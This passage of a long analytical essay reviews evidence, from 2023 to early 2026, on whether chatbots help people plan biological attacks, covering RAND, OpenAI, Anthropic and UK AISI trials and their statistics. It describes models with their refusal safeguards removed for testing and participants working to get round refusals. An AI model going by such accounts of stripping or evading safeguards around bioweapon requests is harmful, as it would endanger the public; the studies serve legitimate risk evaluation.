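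The two to three years that Amodei gave at the hearing ended between July 2025 and July 2026, and he returned to the subject in an essay in 2026. His forecast is hard to score. Because of its condition about safeguards, it has to be tested on a model with its safeguards removed, which few people outside the companies can do. A tester would also need the list of missing pieces, which Anthropic has good reason not to publish, and a rule for how reliably a model must supply each one. And if the chance was 50-50, neither outcome would show that the estimate was bad.

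### Experiments with an open model

In October, the debate turned to open models. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if a developer published a powerful model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

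The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants posed as bioterrorists and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the original and one altered so that it seldom refused, for help with obtaining a particular virus. The researchers told everyone to state their bad intentions openly, and 11 of the 17 did so throughout. These statements were meant to make Meta's version refuse, as a well-protected future model should, while the altered version would show what happened after somebody removed the protection.

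Meta's version of the model almost always refused, whereas the altered one nearly always tried to help. The researchers had a private checklist of the information a person would need, and no participant obtained all of it in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. Whenever participants had missed something important, the researchers asked the altered model themselves and found that it could provide it. They said it could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. The participants often couldn't, and lost a lot of time to invented facts and references.

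The experiment compared a model that refused with one that didn't. It shows what removing safeguards does, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues expected this objection. They didn't claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere, but argued that models make it quicker and easier to judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks feasible. This argument is close to Sandbrink's point about appearances and is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it measured what participants found and not what they would have been willing to attempt.

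Gopal and colleagues report that several participants learned the project would be feasible "for someone with suitable wet lab skills", and cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the skills for one established method. Anyone else would need to acquire those skills or find another route. The paper's case that AI could help with laboratory work is a single sentence near the end, where Gopal and colleagues reason that a tutor able to make honest scientists more productive "can presumably guide nefarious individuals in making plans and following protocols".

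Like the policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the study was mainly about models that didn't exist yet. Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not reached the point where releasing them did more harm than good, then added, without saying when, "Future models will." In *Public Weights?*, a personal post by a colleague of some of the researchers at SecureBio, jefftk (2023) praised several things about the paper but complained that Gopal and colleagues hadn't decided what they were trying to communicate.

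| Warning | Date in 2023 | Kind of help | Evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | March | Designing more destructive weapons | None given | None |
| Soice and colleagues | June | Facts and plans, with a mention of troubleshooting in the abstract | One-hour class exercise with three groups and no internet-only group | None, but "as soon as" scientists identify suitable agents |
| Sandbrink | June, revised later | Teaching, planning, laboratory instructions and troubleshooting, autonomous science | Examples from past weapons programmes | None |
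| Amodei | July | Knowledge missing from Google and textbooks, which he explained in August as including what to do when a protocol fails | Six months of unpublished expert testing | Two to three years |
| Gopal and colleagues | October | Facts and plans, with laboratory guidance presumed for future models | 17 people, one to three hours, no internet-only group | None, but "future models" |

### How the warnings reached the public

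Some newspapers reported Amodei's testimony carefully. The Washington Times (2023) quoted his remarks about knowledge missing from Google and textbooks, and included the words "incompletely and unreliably". Others reported the alarming forecast without the explanation. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, he feared that people could use AI to create dangerous virus strains "in as little as two years". Kasperowicz (2023) wrote in Fox News's *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* that AI could be just a few years from giving bad actors the capacity for biological attacks. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) opened with the prospect of AI overtaking human intelligence and "even helping to produce weapons of mass destruction".

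Amodei did say that many more people might become able to carry out attacks, so none of these sentences is a wild distortion. But they omit that his argument depended on a few difficult steps, and that models at the time usually failed at them.

Science|Business came closer to describing laboratory guidance when it reported Amodei's forecast as a substantial risk that a chatbot would be able to "walk users through every step". Amodei had spoken of a model filling in the missing steps, on the assumption that people could find the others themselves, so the paraphrase overstated his claim. The same article reported that the chatbots in the MIT class had left out key steps. It also quoted two objections that became much more prominent later. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists said that the average person lacks the necessary laboratory know-how, which takes several years to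 acquire. Oliver Crook, who develops biological design tools at Oxford, was less worried about high school students than about scientists with doctorates moving into unfamiliar fields.

Politicians tended to make the threat larger or nearer. Hendrix records that Senator Richard Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that "a number of" the witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that they might be closer. In the opening statements that followed, only Amodei gave a timeline for biology, of two to three years. Blumenthal later imagined a superhuman AI that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". In reply, Amodei distinguished people misusing models from truly autonomous AI, which he expected to take longer.

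Two senators also cited the classroom exercise when they asked Congress's audit office to investigate whether AI could help people make biological weapons, according to Science|Business. In November, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions", as quoted in Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. Her phrase is closer to Matheny's worry about design than to what the students did in their hour with the chatbots.

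People who followed the debate through such reports could reasonably think the claim was about chatbots handing out instructions for weapons, so talk of troubleshooting a year or two later would look to them like a new argument. Listeners to Amodei's podcast interview had already heard it. The charge of moving the goalposts is therefore much stronger against the public version of the warning than against Amodei or Sandbrink, though Amodei's own wording at the hearing helped create that version.

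Specialists also simplified the claims. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cites Soice and colleagues and Gopal and colleagues among research showing that models can "share information related to biological threat creation", and describes Anthropic's statements as pointing to similar findings. This is an accurate summary of the two MIT experiments, but it leaves out the unwritten laboratory knowledge that Amodei had said was his real concern. The controlled studies that followed began with information and planning.

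## What the planning studies tested and found

Neither MIT experiment included a group that used only the internet. RAND and OpenAI published studies that did, within a week of each other in January 2024. In both, participants wrote either a plan or a set of answers, and experts graded the text. Neither study found a statistically significant difference between participants who used only the internet and those who also used AI.

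### RAND's teams

RAND released preliminary findings in October 2023. It told its newsletter readers then that chatbots could produce worrying answers, but that nobody yet knew whether these added anything to the harmful information already online. Mouton, Lucas and Guest tried to find out in the final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*.

RAND wrote four fictional scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, and formed 12 teams of three researchers to play the attackers. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which dated from the summer of 2023. Ideally, a team included a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone used to working with language models. The teams had seven weeks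 to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the graders did not consider whether anyone could have done it.

Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues then multiplied each plan's biological score by its operational score and took the square root, which penalises uneven scores. Two scores of 3 give 3.0, for example, while a 5 and a 1 give 2.2. The experts also met for two days to discuss their scores. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained it first, followed by the expert who had given the highest, and everyone scored the plan again after the discussion.

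The internet-only teams averaged 3.52. Teams with LLM A averaged 0.12 points more (p = 0.87, meaning that if the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide 87% of the time). Teams with LLM B averaged 0.56 points less (p = 0.25). Together, the eight teams with a chatbot averaged 0.22 points less than the four without one (p = 0.64). No team's plan reached 7, the lowest score the graders considered satisfactory.

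The chat records suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused so many questions that its users went back to search engines. One team said LLM A saved time but offered nothing that wasn't already in the literature. LLM B refused less often, but its users had to check its answers. One LLM B team said it had been getting the information it needed, but it received the lowest score of the 12.

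RAND also ran three extra teams on one of the scenarios. Two had a chatbot but little experience of either biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest marks in the study. The other team, whose members were very experienced with language models but not with biology, scored 5.24, the highest mark. After going through the records, Mouton and colleagues attributed that result mainly to careful reading of academic papers rather than to skilled use of the chatbot. The mark is also not quite comparable with the others, because only four experts graded this plan and it skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average.

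Walsh (2024), who reviewed both studies in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, took from this that it probably matters more who is on a team than whether the team has a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues thought so too. In a study with only four internet-only teams, this is a serious problem, since one odd team makes up a quarter of the comparison group. (One of the four spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.)

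Readers of *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that the teams had used models with their safeguards in place. The result might therefore not apply to an open model with its safeguards removed, like the version of Llama 2 that Gopal and colleagues had made. Another reader doubted that the safeguards had changed the result, citing the records of the highest-scoring team. OpenAI's study came closer to resolving the question, because a quarter of its participants had a version of the model that didn't refuse.

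### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to work with the internet alone and half to work with the internet and GPT-4. Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written research tasks. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard one. The expert graders did not know which participants had access to GPT-4.

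On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. On a similar scale for completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved time or made the answers more original. It called this "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

The biologists gained more than the students, which might surprise someone worried about novices. But the two groups used different versions of the model, and the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get round refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

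The completeness scale rewarded people for including the "tacit information" needed to carry out the main steps, so OpenAI was already trying to test for unwritten know-how in January 2024. But a written answer can only show know-how that can be put into words. The gain in completeness also may not have been a gain in knowledge, because, as OpenAI pointed out, language models tend to write long, detailed answers, while people using a search engine don't always record everything they find.

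OpenAI had also expected technical information to be harder to find online. After seeing how easily participants found protocols and troubleshooting advice, it concluded that a lack of laboratory access or relevant expertise was the more likely obstacle. 1a3orn had made much the same point in criticizing the policy literature a few months earlier.

### The disputed correction

OpenAI's null result also depended on a statistical choice. The study compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures and five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which makes as many as 50 comparisons. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 50 comparisons would produce two or three false positives on average even if GPT-4 had no effect. The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons.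 With 50 comparisons, a result would count as significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time.

With the correction, none of the study's results were statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, because no correction would have been needed. Walsh reports that critics seized on this. He writes that without the correction, the study would have found the chatbot potentially useful to people who want to make biological threats.

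Who is right depends on when OpenAI chose its main measure. If it had named total accuracy in advance, the other comparisons would have been secondary and the correction unnecessary. Choosing it afterwards from 50 results would be the kind of cherry-picking the correction is meant to prevent. OpenAI's method does not fit well with its own argument, though. It wrote that standard statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas missing a real effect may be much worse in a test for danger. That reasoning supports a less demanding threshold, or at least a larger study.

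Neither side's choice changes the size of the gain, which was less than one point out of ten for the biologists. Statistical significance would make the gain less likely to be a fluke, but wouldn't make it large enough to matter. OpenAI said it didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous.

### How large a gain the studies could miss

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. An invented example with OpenAI's group sizes shows how low it can be. Suppose two groups of 25 people take a test marked out of 10, and that individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around their average) of 2 points. Even if the chatbot is useless, the two averages will differ a little, because by luck one group will contain abler people. The typical size of this accidental gap, called the standard error, is

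2 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.57 points.

A gap usually has to be about twice the standard error to count as statistically significant, which here means about 1.14 points. If the chatbot really adds 1.14 points, half of all such trials will miss the effect because chance will bring the measured gap below that threshold. To detect the effect in four trials out of five, the real gain has to be about 1.6 points, or 0.8 standard deviations. With a gain that large, the average chatbot user would outscore nearly four-fifths of the internet-only group.

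Smaller gains would usually be missed. In this example, a real gain of 0.88 points, which OpenAI measured for its biologists, would be statistically significant in only about one trial in three. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 80 people in each group. OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons made effects even harder to detect. If the correction covered 50 comparisons, the real effect in any one of them would have had to be about 1.2 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that it could only have detected very large effects.

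RAND's study was smaller still. Mouton and colleagues wrote that it could have detected a difference of about 1.0 on the nine-point scale, and that detecting one as small as 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.45. With 12 teams, a measured gap must be a little over twice that, or about 1.0, to be statistically significant. If chatbots had really made plans a full point better, the study would have missed the improvement about half the time. Its result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8.

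A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, which on RAND's scale still means multiple flaws. The study was too small to show that the chatbots of 2023 made no difference to planning, but it is reasonable evidence that they didn't turn bad plans into good ones.

### Which claims the results counted against

These studies should have made people much less confident that the chatbots available in 2023 could give an ordinary group a workable plan, an idea newspaper readers could easily have picked up.

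RAND summarised its findings by saying that the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack", but it had measured only the quality of plans, and the risk also depends on what people can do in a laboratory. Walsh made this objection, and thought OpenAI's phrase about "biological threat creation" might also be an overstatement, since its participants had produced only text. In the body of the RAND report, Mouton and colleagues were more careful, writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

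The studies also provided little evidence about novices. RAND chose most members of its 12 main teams for their relevant knowledge, and it had no comparable internet-only team for its two inexperienced teams. OpenAI's students had all studied some biology. The 2023 warnings were largely about people with no training, so neither study tested the group that caused the most concern. A chatbot might help untrained people more because they have more to learn, or less because they can't tell when it is wrong.

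Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast came through untouched, because it was about missing laboratory knowledge, and these studies tested written work with the models of 2023.

After RAND published its results, Mouton told DailyAI that future models might still be able to close the knowledge gap. Repeating the experiment with better models would test this.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran a similar study in 2025 and described it in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document that reports its tests of the new model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps they needed to cover.

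The internet-only group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic calculated as 2.53 times the internet-only score, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Under the same marking scheme, the ratio for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53.

This is a much larger effect than either study found in 2024. Confidence in it depends on what Anthropic meant by the "± 13%" it attached to both the 25% and the 63%. If that is the spread between individual participants, the gap is about six times its standard error, and luck is a very unlikely explanation. If it is the uncertainty in each average, the gap is only about twice its standard error, which is borderline with groups this small.

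Anthropic had worked out two thresholds for this trial. Uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk. The trial could not have reached the second threshold, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even a perfect score would be only 4 times as high. The ratio is also very sensitive to the internet-only group's score. If that group had scored 20%, the same 63% would have been more than 3 times as high, which is over the lower threshold. If it had scored 30%, the ratio would have been 2.1. Anthropic treated 2.53 as too close to 2.8 to rule out the level of danger that calls for stricter safeguards, which is sensible given how easily the ratio could have changed.

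Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, also had at least one critical failure, so a plan can score 63% and still not work. Anthropic called written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a footnote presents the trial as an important update to RAND's null result, which it attributes to "a similar research design". The designs were similar in that some people had a chatbot and some didn't, but they differed in ways that probably favoured Claude:

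- RAND's teams had to contend with refusals, while Anthropic had removed the safeguards.
- A RAND team could put in 240 hours of work between its three members. Anthropic allowed two days, and a tool that speeds up reading should matter more when time is short.
- RAND's graders judged whether a whole plan would work, whereas Deloitte gave marks for each important step.

Better models must explain some of the difference between the two results, because Anthropic's own scores rose from one model to the next. But the comparison with RAND can't show how much.

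Few others were running such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an index of seven AI developers, lists this one for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then a year and a half old. Walsh had warned in 2024 that people would suspect a conflict of interest if companies paid for their own studies, but that independent researchers might not get access to unreleased or modified models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to make its models look safe, but a worrying result would support its public position on AI risk, so it is hard to say which way any bias would run. It would be more useful for independent researchers to repeat the trial than to guess at the company's motives.

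### Harder trials in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also reported a harder written trial, in which people used Claude to develop detailed virology protocols. The trial checked for a higher level of danger than the one Anthropic had been unable to rule out for Opus 4. Anthropic would consider this higher level ruled out if the protocols averaged more than 1.8 critical failures, each of which would keep a protocol from working.

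| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

The average stayed well above 1.8 with all three models. People using Opus 4.6, the newest of the three, did worse than people using Opus 4.5. Each extra day allowed went with better scores and fewer failures, and Anthropic acknowledged that the unequal time limits might explain some of the differences. All of these participants had Claude, so their results measure uplift only when compared with those of an internet-only group given the same deadline.

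*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a lower average of 4.3 critical failures for people using that model, and reports that nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial built around catastrophic scenarios, the graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

The planning claim therefore seems to have been more premature than false in 2023. By 2025 a chatbot did seem to help people write much better plans in a couple of days, though the evidence comes mainly from one company's small trials, and the plans still had serious faults. Anthropic also kept testing planning after the null results of 2024 and reported larger gains, which complicates the accusation of moved goalposts. The critics' other objection still stands, because a better plan matters only if planning was what stopped people, and none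 of these trials asked anyone to carry a plan out.

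## How the claims turned to laboratory troubleshooting

OpenAI announced its null result on 31 January 2024. In the study's introduction, it already described a hypothetical attacker who used a very capable model to write a protocol, troubleshoot laboratory work or even run some of the steps. It said it had studied access to information first because that seemed the most immediate risk from systems whose main strength was pulling together existing text.

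This suggests that OpenAI always saw laboratory help as part of the danger and began with the part it could test. But OpenAI already knew the results when it published the explanation, so Amodei's podcast interview, nearly six months earlier, is better evidence of an early prediction.

### From written answers to the bench

On 10 July 2024, a little over five months after the null result, OpenAI (2024) announced that it would work with Los Alamos National Laboratory on a different kind of experiment, in which experts and novices would carry out a safe protocol of standard laboratory tasks and troubleshoot it when it went wrong. The researchers would measure how much GPT-4o, a new multimodal model, improved the participants' accuracy and the number of tasks they finished. A novice could point a camera at the equipment and ask what was wrong, which is easier than describing a problem in writing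 when you don't know what the parts are called.

OpenAI called the written tasks behind its January result "indicative" but said they did not fully capture the skills needed for laboratory work. Walsh had made much the same criticism in March. Erick LeBrun, a research scientist quoted in the announcement by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), said that ways of measuring the dangers remained "largely unexplored".

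Someone who suspects moved goalposts will notice that a company with a disappointing result had found a new thing to test. But the new experiment could have disappointed too, and OpenAI announced it before anyone knew the outcome. That is hard to square with the idea that the company wanted a claim nobody could check. (Los Alamos researchers reported a pilot in 2025.)

The next few models came out before the experiment was finished, and in the meantime OpenAI added laboratory know-how to its written tests. In its system card for GPT-4o, from August 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 69% on a set of questions about "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". The model answered each question ten times, and only the most common answer was scored. OpenAI had also repeated its planning study, this time randomly assigning experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or a version that did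 not refuse requests.

OpenAI (2024) described the new questions in the card for its o1-preview and o1-mini models, published on 12 September. They were multiple-choice, and OpenAI had written them with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that designed the tasks for the January study. To answer a tacit-knowledge question, an outsider would have to track down the people who wrote a paper or know somebody in the field. Only people who had tried a protocol themselves were supposed to know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. Both sets of questions test weak tacit knowledge, since somebody knew each answer and could write it down.

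OpenAI wrote that the new models, tested without their safety training, "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on these questions. They scored 70.0% and 69.1%, against 66.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had scored 69% in its own system card a month earlier, when OpenAI used the most common of ten answers instead of 32. A sudden jump in the models' scores does not explain why this new category of test was introduced.

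Tests of written answers also came to cover how easy the answers would be to carry out in a laboratory. OpenAI had 44 biologists compare its models' answers with some of the best answers that experts had written using the internet. The biologists judged o1-preview's answer more accurate 72% of the time and easier to carry out in a laboratory 74% of the time. Nobody carried out any of the answers, so the second figure reflects only the biologists' judgement of the text.

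OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the two models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace." The company was using the sceptics' argument to explain why its own product was safe enough to release, but it had no more evidence for that argument than anyone else. The Los Alamos tests were still in development, and the written questions OpenAI used as an early indicator of their results could not settle whether the models could replace those skills.

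OpenAI also still made a narrower version of the planning claim. It rated both models a medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and said this might be an early sign of later developments. The card for the full o1 model that December added 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had faced in their careers. The o1 models did only slightly better on them than o1-preview had.

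### How companies define a novice

OpenAI sets out its levels of risk in its Preparedness Framework, whose first version, from December 2023, came about a month before the null result. In that version, a model reached the high level if it let anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory university course in biology, create a threat. At the medium level, where the user is an expert, OpenAI listed tacit knowledge as one kind of help a model might give. The April 2025 revision describes the user at the high level as a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's comparable threshold is about people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

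These definitions specify a user and an outcome but not the kind of help. A model could reach the threshold by supplying facts, planning or fixing failed experiments, so a company could switch from one kind of test to another without changing the definition. The developers' written threshold hardly moved, but they changed their minds about what evidence would show that a model had reached it.

The user is also more capable than the word "novice" suggests. Someone with a science degree may never have held a pipette, but can read a technical paper and knows roughly what a controlled experiment is. Politicians who warned about "anyone" were describing a much larger group than people with science degrees.

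By April 2025, OpenAI was describing its models as approaching the high level. Seven months earlier, it had said that non-experts lacked hands-on skills that no model could replace. Better written answers could not have improved anyone's manual skill, so the two statements are consistent only if much of what OpenAI had called hands-on skill was knowing what to do next, which a model can explain in writing. That may be true, but it needed to be tested in a laboratory.

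### A forecast tied to a test score

Meanwhile, experts were estimating what such test scores would mean for biological risk. The main survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a TIME report carried by Wish Pittsburgh. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the results for 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

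The institute then asked them to suppose that, in early 2026, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's written troubleshooting test. Under that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose from about 0.3% to 1.5%. Most participants did not expect AI to reach that score until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

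The experts therefore badly underestimated how fast the scores would rise, and the capability arrived years before they expected it. This is good evidence against the idea that people who worried about AI were inventing capabilities to suit their argument. It does not show that the risk rose fivefold, because the 1.5% is what the experts thought they would believe if they learned of the score, and nobody has checked that belief against any epidemic.

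Someone who expected AI to pass a hard test in 2032, and was then told it would pass in 2026, would probably conclude that AI was improving faster than they had thought in many ways. They would raise their estimate of the danger partly for that reason, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of troubleshooting help, either.

Another answer in the same survey suggests that the numbers are rough. The institute asked about a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular live virus. This is an enormous practical ability, far more alarming than a score on a written test, yet the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, slightly less than for the test score. Medians from a few dozen people can easily come out in an odd order, and respondents may have pictured the two worlds differently. But the experts did not clearly distinguish answering questions about laboratory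 work from enabling people to do it. (If companies also prevented users from getting round safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders, the 1.25% fell to 0.4%.)

A later survey is a partial check on that prediction. Parry and colleagues questioned their forecasters after Active Site approached them in August 2025, by which time o3 had met the earlier survey's condition. If experts had raised their estimates as the first group predicted, the median should have been near 1.5%. It was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader category that also included any outbreak causing a trillion dollars in damage. This makes the fivefold increase look less like settled expert opinion, but it doesn't show that anyone went back on a prediction, because the two panels contained different people and some of the second may not have known about o3's score.

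Sixty-five forecasters answered again after learning that Active Site's trial had found no significant benefit from AI. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. People who respond to a null result by switching to a different claim don't usually lower their estimates, so this counts in the forecasters' favour, though nearly half of them didn't change theirs.

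The institute's survey also included the older kind of claim. Another of its 13 scenarios was strong performance on long written questions about making biological threats, and the institute thought AI had probably already achieved this too.

### Can skill be put into words?

Most of these changes assume that laboratory know-how is separate from facts, and that a model has to supply that know-how to be dangerous. In June 2025, Brent and McKelvey rejected that assumption in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They argued that safety assessments wrongly suppose that biological weapons require skills people can learn only by doing and can't easily describe. They also thought that existing benchmarks missed much of the help that AI could give.

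RAND published a revised version that December. To show how far a person can get with written instructions, Brent and McKelvey discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also cite past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses as evidence that people can describe such work in writing. They questioned three chatbots released in 2024 about a virology procedure and judged that the chatbots could guide a user through it accurately.

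If Brent and McKelvey are right, a chatbot that provides good enough text is already providing the skill, so the sceptics lose their best objection and the original claim of 2023 needs no revision. Most people who warn about AI responded to the tacit-knowledge objection by looking for tacit knowledge in the models, but Brent and McKelvey rejected its premise.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence does not fully support their conclusion. The Norwegian case involves chemistry, where Danzig and colleagues expected documents to be more useful than in biology. It is also a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because it succeeded. The sceptics rely just as heavily on a single failure, that of Aum Shinrikyo, and we can't estimate from either case how often a determined amateur with good instructions would succeed.

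In Brent and McKelvey's test of the chatbots, two specialists read the advice and found it accurate, but no novice tried to use it. That weakens the test, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection was that a beginner can't judge such advice. The Soviet plants she describes had accurate protocols too. Unlike the chatbots, though, those protocols couldn't answer questions, and the plants were trying to manufacture a military weapon, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter against Brent and McKelvey.

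RAND published this paper less than two years after its own study found that chatbots made no measurable difference to planning. The two are compatible, because Mouton and colleagues had graded plans made with older models, while Brent and McKelvey examined later ones and argued about what text can convey. RAND could stand by its earlier result without treating it as a guide to newer systems.

Other institutions combined the two claims. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, writes that AI models can help users search the literature and troubleshoot, and can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge" that used to take decades to acquire. It says this lowers "informational barriers". Because that phrase counts know-how as information, a reader can't tell whether the claim has changed since 2023.

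### The British government's figures

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of the institute's own testing of more than 30 models. Its biology findings range from factual questions to laboratory work.

In one study, the institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. RAND and OpenAI had looked for this kind of effect in January 2024 and not found it, and the institute is a government body that doesn't sell a model. Together with Anthropic's trials, the study makes a good case that AI had become a real help with written planning by 2025.

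Odds are easy to misread, though. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose 20% of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.18, which corresponds to a success rate of 54%. People with AI would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times. If half the internet-only group had succeeded, people with AI would be only about 1.6 times as likely to succeed.

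Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely". That would be roughly right only if very few people succeeded without AI, and the institute did not publish the success rates. The institute had also tried out selected protocols in a laboratory to check that its scoring system distinguished workable protocols from unworkable ones. Transformer described this as testing the ability itself in a real laboratory. The trials make the scores more believable, but they don't show that the people who wrote the protocols could have followed them.

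The institute had also written open-ended questions about common problems in experiments. A model first beat human experts on these in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did. Experts averaged 44% on the biology questions, while the best models scored a little over 80%. Models did not overtake the experts on questions that included photographs until mid-2025.

The boldest claim in the UK AI Security Institute's report was that, in studies it had not published, novices with a language model could complete difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute gave no success rate and no comparison with novices who had only the internet. Novices with AI could also succeed in Active Site's trial, where about 5% of them completed the core tasks, but so did about 7% of the internet-only group. Heavier users may have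 succeeded more often because they were keener, or they may have used the model more because they got further and had more questions.

The institute did not withdraw its earlier claims about facts. It reported that models had overtaken biologists with doctorates on general questions in early 2024 and had since pulled well ahead. But it wrote on its website that knowledge alone was "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate can give. A government body was now separating knowledge from laboratory support, as 1a3orn had asked people to do in 2023.

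### The wording in early 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worried that a model could guide a person of average ability through a complicated process, finding and fixing mistakes along the way. He compared this to technical support for someone who doesn't understand computers, though it would probably last weeks or months.

This is recognisably the claim he made on the podcast in 2023, when he spoke of knowing what to change after a protocol goes wrong. He did not withdraw the earlier version, and maintained that Google never had all the necessary information. He accused the sceptics of giving up the argument that it did and claiming instead that models could not help with the whole job.

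However, he had made the claim larger. In 2023 the model had to fill in some missing pieces. Now it also had to keep a project going, which means keeping track of what the person did last week and identifying when an early mistake is causing a later failure. A model could answer every question on a troubleshooting test and still be bad at this, because somebody who knows what matters has already described the problem in each question.

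The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which has more than a hundred expert contributors. Its second edition came out on 3 February 2026. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary published that day, describes the year between the two editions as "a fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research". The report itself was more careful, saying that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

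The first edition, a year earlier, had said it was uncertain whether such models were of practical use to novices. The second edition did not contradict this, since being uncertain also means being unable to rule it out, but it changed what a reader would assume by default. Active Site's trial, the largest attempt to test directly whether models help novices, came out later the same month.

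## What written troubleshooting tests measure

Much of the evidence that AI can help with laboratory work comes from written tests, in which a model or a person reads about an experiment that went wrong and answers questions about it. Whether a model's high score means it could help a novice depends on what the questions require and on whether a person using the model does as well as the model does alone.

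### How SecureBio built its virology test

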